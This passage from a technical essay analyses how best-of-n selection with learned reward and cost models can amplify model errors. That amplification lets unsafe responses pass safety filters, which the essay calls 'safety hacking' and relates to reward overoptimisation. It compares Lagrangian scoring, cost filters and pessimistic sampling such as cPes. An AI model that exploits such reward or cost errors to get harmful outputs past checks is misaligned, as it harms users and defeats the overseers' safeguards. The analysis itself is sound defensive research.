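Wachi and colleagues don't analyse the Lagrangian score, but their argument extends to it. The following is a derivation and not a published result. Write the measured reward as r = r* + e and the measured cost as c = c* + f, where r* and c* are the correct values and e and f are errors. Then

r − λc = (r* − λc*) + (e − λf)

Let a(t) be the probability that a sampled response is safe and has a Lagrangian score above t, and let b(t) be the probability that it is unsafe and has a score above t. Both of the earlier bounds then apply to the probability of returning an unsafe response, because the proof uses only the order of the scores. Under Lagrangian scoring, however, every unsafe response is a candidate for selection, including those whose cost the model measures correctly.

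**Reward errors.** A large enough reward error can therefore outweigh a correct cost. Suppose safe responses score at most 8 at λ = 1, as D does, and one response in ten is unsafe, with a correct reward of 5 and a correct cost of 3, so its score should be 2. An unsafe response beats every safe one if its reward error exceeds 6. If reward errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, this happens for 0.13% of unsafe responses. The probability of returning an unsafe response is then at least 0.3% with 20 candidates, 13% with 1,000 and 74% with 10,000. A cost filter at d = 0 would reject all the unsafe responses at any batch size.

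Raising λ helps against this error. At λ = 2, D scores 12 and the unsafe response should score −1, so the unsafe response would win only if the reward error exceeded 13, or 6.5 standard deviations, which practically never happens.

Lagrangian scoring multiplies the cost model's error by λ. If the reward error e and the cost error f are independent, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the cost error accounts for 6% of the variance of the combined error, e − λf, at λ = 0.5. It accounts for half at λ = 2 and 96% at λ = 10. At a very high λ, the rule returns the candidate with the lowest estimated cost, which may be the one whose cost the model underestimates most.

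Suppose twenty candidates all have a true cost of 0, and the cost errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest measured cost is then −1.87 on average with twenty candidates and −2.51 with a hundred. The measured average would meet a budget of −1.8 even though the true average is 0. Calibrating λ on measured costs can't reveal this, because the calibration data contain the same errors.

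The cost filter selects by reward among the candidates that pass, without favoring those with the lowest measured costs. At d = 0, about half of these candidates pass. If reward and cost errors are unrelated, the selected response has an average measured cost of −0.80 at any batch size, apart from infeasible batches. The measured cost still understates the true cost, but drawing more samples doesn't increase the error.

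The Lagrangian score has an advantage when unsafe responses only just pass the threshold. If C is unsafe but the cost model gives it −0.5, the filter at d = 0 returns C, while the Lagrangian score at λ = 1 returns D. The filter is therefore riskier when the cost model makes small errors near the threshold, while the Lagrangian score at a high λ is riskier when the model occasionally gives harmful responses very low costs.

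Errors in the reward and cost models may also reinforce each other. The two models in *Safe RLHF* share a starting model and a set of question-and-answer pairs, so an unusual style of response could receive both too high a reward and too low a cost. Chittepu and colleagues present r − λc as a scoring signal for any method of generating text at run time. A method that steers generation towards high scores could produce these mis-scored responses more often than independent sampling does, although Wachi and colleagues' theory doesn't cover that case.

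### Limiting how strongly selection favours high scores

One way to reduce amplification is to keep selection from concentrating too much on the top candidates. Wachi and colleagues measure this concentration with a coverage coefficient. They divide each response's probability after selection by its probability under the filtered distribution, square the ratio, and average the result over the filtered distribution. The coefficient is 1 when selection picks a feasible response at random. When it picks the best of m feasible candidates and there are no ties, the coefficient is m²/(2m − 1), which is about 10 for m = 20 and keeps growing with m.

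Let κ be the unsafe share of the filtered distribution and V the coverage coefficient. Whatever the selection method, the probability of returning an unsafe response differs from κ by at most

√( (V − 1) · κ · (1 − κ) )

If V is bounded, the amplification is too, no matter how many candidates the system samples. With κ = 1% and V = 3, the probability is at most about 15%, though the actual rate can be far lower.

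Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes), which works as follows:

1. Filter the candidates as usual, leaving m feasible ones.
2. Clip their rewards to a fixed range, so that no extreme score can dominate.
3. Find the number ν for which the average of max((r − ν)/β, 0) over the feasible candidates is 1.
4. Return a feasible candidate at random, with probability max((r − ν)/β, 0)/m.

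In the batch of five at d = 0, the feasible candidates C, D and E have rewards of 5, 4 and 3. With β = 1, ν is 3, and the method returns C two-thirds of the time, D one-third and E never. With β = 5, the probabilities are 40%, 33% and 27%. With β at or below 1/3, it always returns C, as the cost filter does. For the whole filtered distribution, the coverage coefficient is at most 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the reward range.

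In the simulation, cPes with β = 1 kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every batch size. With β = 0.02, the unsafe share reached 15% at 8,192 candidates. In the language-model test with Beaver, the unsafe rate for cPes also stayed closer to that of a random feasible response than the cost filter's rate did. But with Skywork and 256 candidates, 8.7% of cPes responses were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for ordinary cost-filtered selection. Skywork tended to rank safe responses higher, and cPes gave up part of that benefit by following the ranking less closely.

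cPes therefore protects against a reward model that favours unsafe responses, at the price of gaining less from one that favours safe responses. An operator who can test the reward model on labelled candidates may do better by choosing a good one. Neither approach removes the unsafe responses that the filter has already let through.

### Is best-of-n itself the problem?

cPes adapts a method from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, who study best-of-n with a single imperfect reward model and no safety filter. Their concern is reward overoptimisation, where selecting harder for the learned reward eventually lowers the true reward. In one of their tests, on the GSM8K set of school maths problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising.

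Suppose we compare best-of-n with a better policy that is not too far from the base model. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. Up to constants and logarithms, best-of-n's average true reward falls short of the better policy's by at most the sum of a term proportional to 1/n and ε√n. As n grows, the first term shrinks because larger batches contain better responses, but the second grows because they also contain larger reward-model errors.

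With the best choice of n, the bound on best-of-n's shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. Their pessimistic method achieves a bound proportional to ε, the best possible rate, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. For ε = 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n can match the better rate if no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the base model, but this condition is hard to meet for long texts.

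Sriraman and Block use different measures and reach a conclusion more favourable to best-of-n. They judge success by win rate against the base model instead of average reward, and the reward model's error by how often it orders pairs of responses wrongly. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can do much worse. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic method, either in quality or in the number of samples needed.

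The two results are compatible because a rare but very bad response can greatly lower the average reward while barely changing the win rate. For ordinary differences in helpfulness, the win rate may be the better measure. For serious harm, the severity of a rare failure matters, so Sriraman and Block's result offers little reassurance about safety hacking. Neither paper analyses a filter whose feasible set contains unsafe responses.

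Too large a batch is a problem even for win rate, because the error term in Sriraman and Block's bound is roughly n times the share of pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. The first *Safe RLHF* reward model disagreed with raters on about 22% of test pairs, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at n = 20, although some of that disagreement was noise in the ratings.

Their remedy is simpler than cPes. It samples n candidates and returns one at random from the top 1/M of them by reward, where M stays fixed as n grows. If the same idea is applied after a cost filter, we can again derive a simple limit on safety hacking. With m feasible candidates, each has at most an M/m chance of being selected, and on average κm of them are unsafe, so the probability of returning an unsafe response is at most Mκ.

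With twenty feasible candidates and M = 5, the system picks at random from the top four. If κ is 1%, at most 5% of its responses are unsafe, and this limit stays the same for larger batches. Taking the single highest reward could return an unsafe response 18% of the time with twenty feasible candidates and 63% with a hundred. Picking from the top four does lower the learned reward. The selected response scores higher than a new feasible one about 88% of the time, compared with 95% for the best of twenty. At the 9.1% contamination in Wachi and colleagues' experiment, the limit would be 46%, so this kind of cap is useful only when the filter lets very few unsafe responses through.
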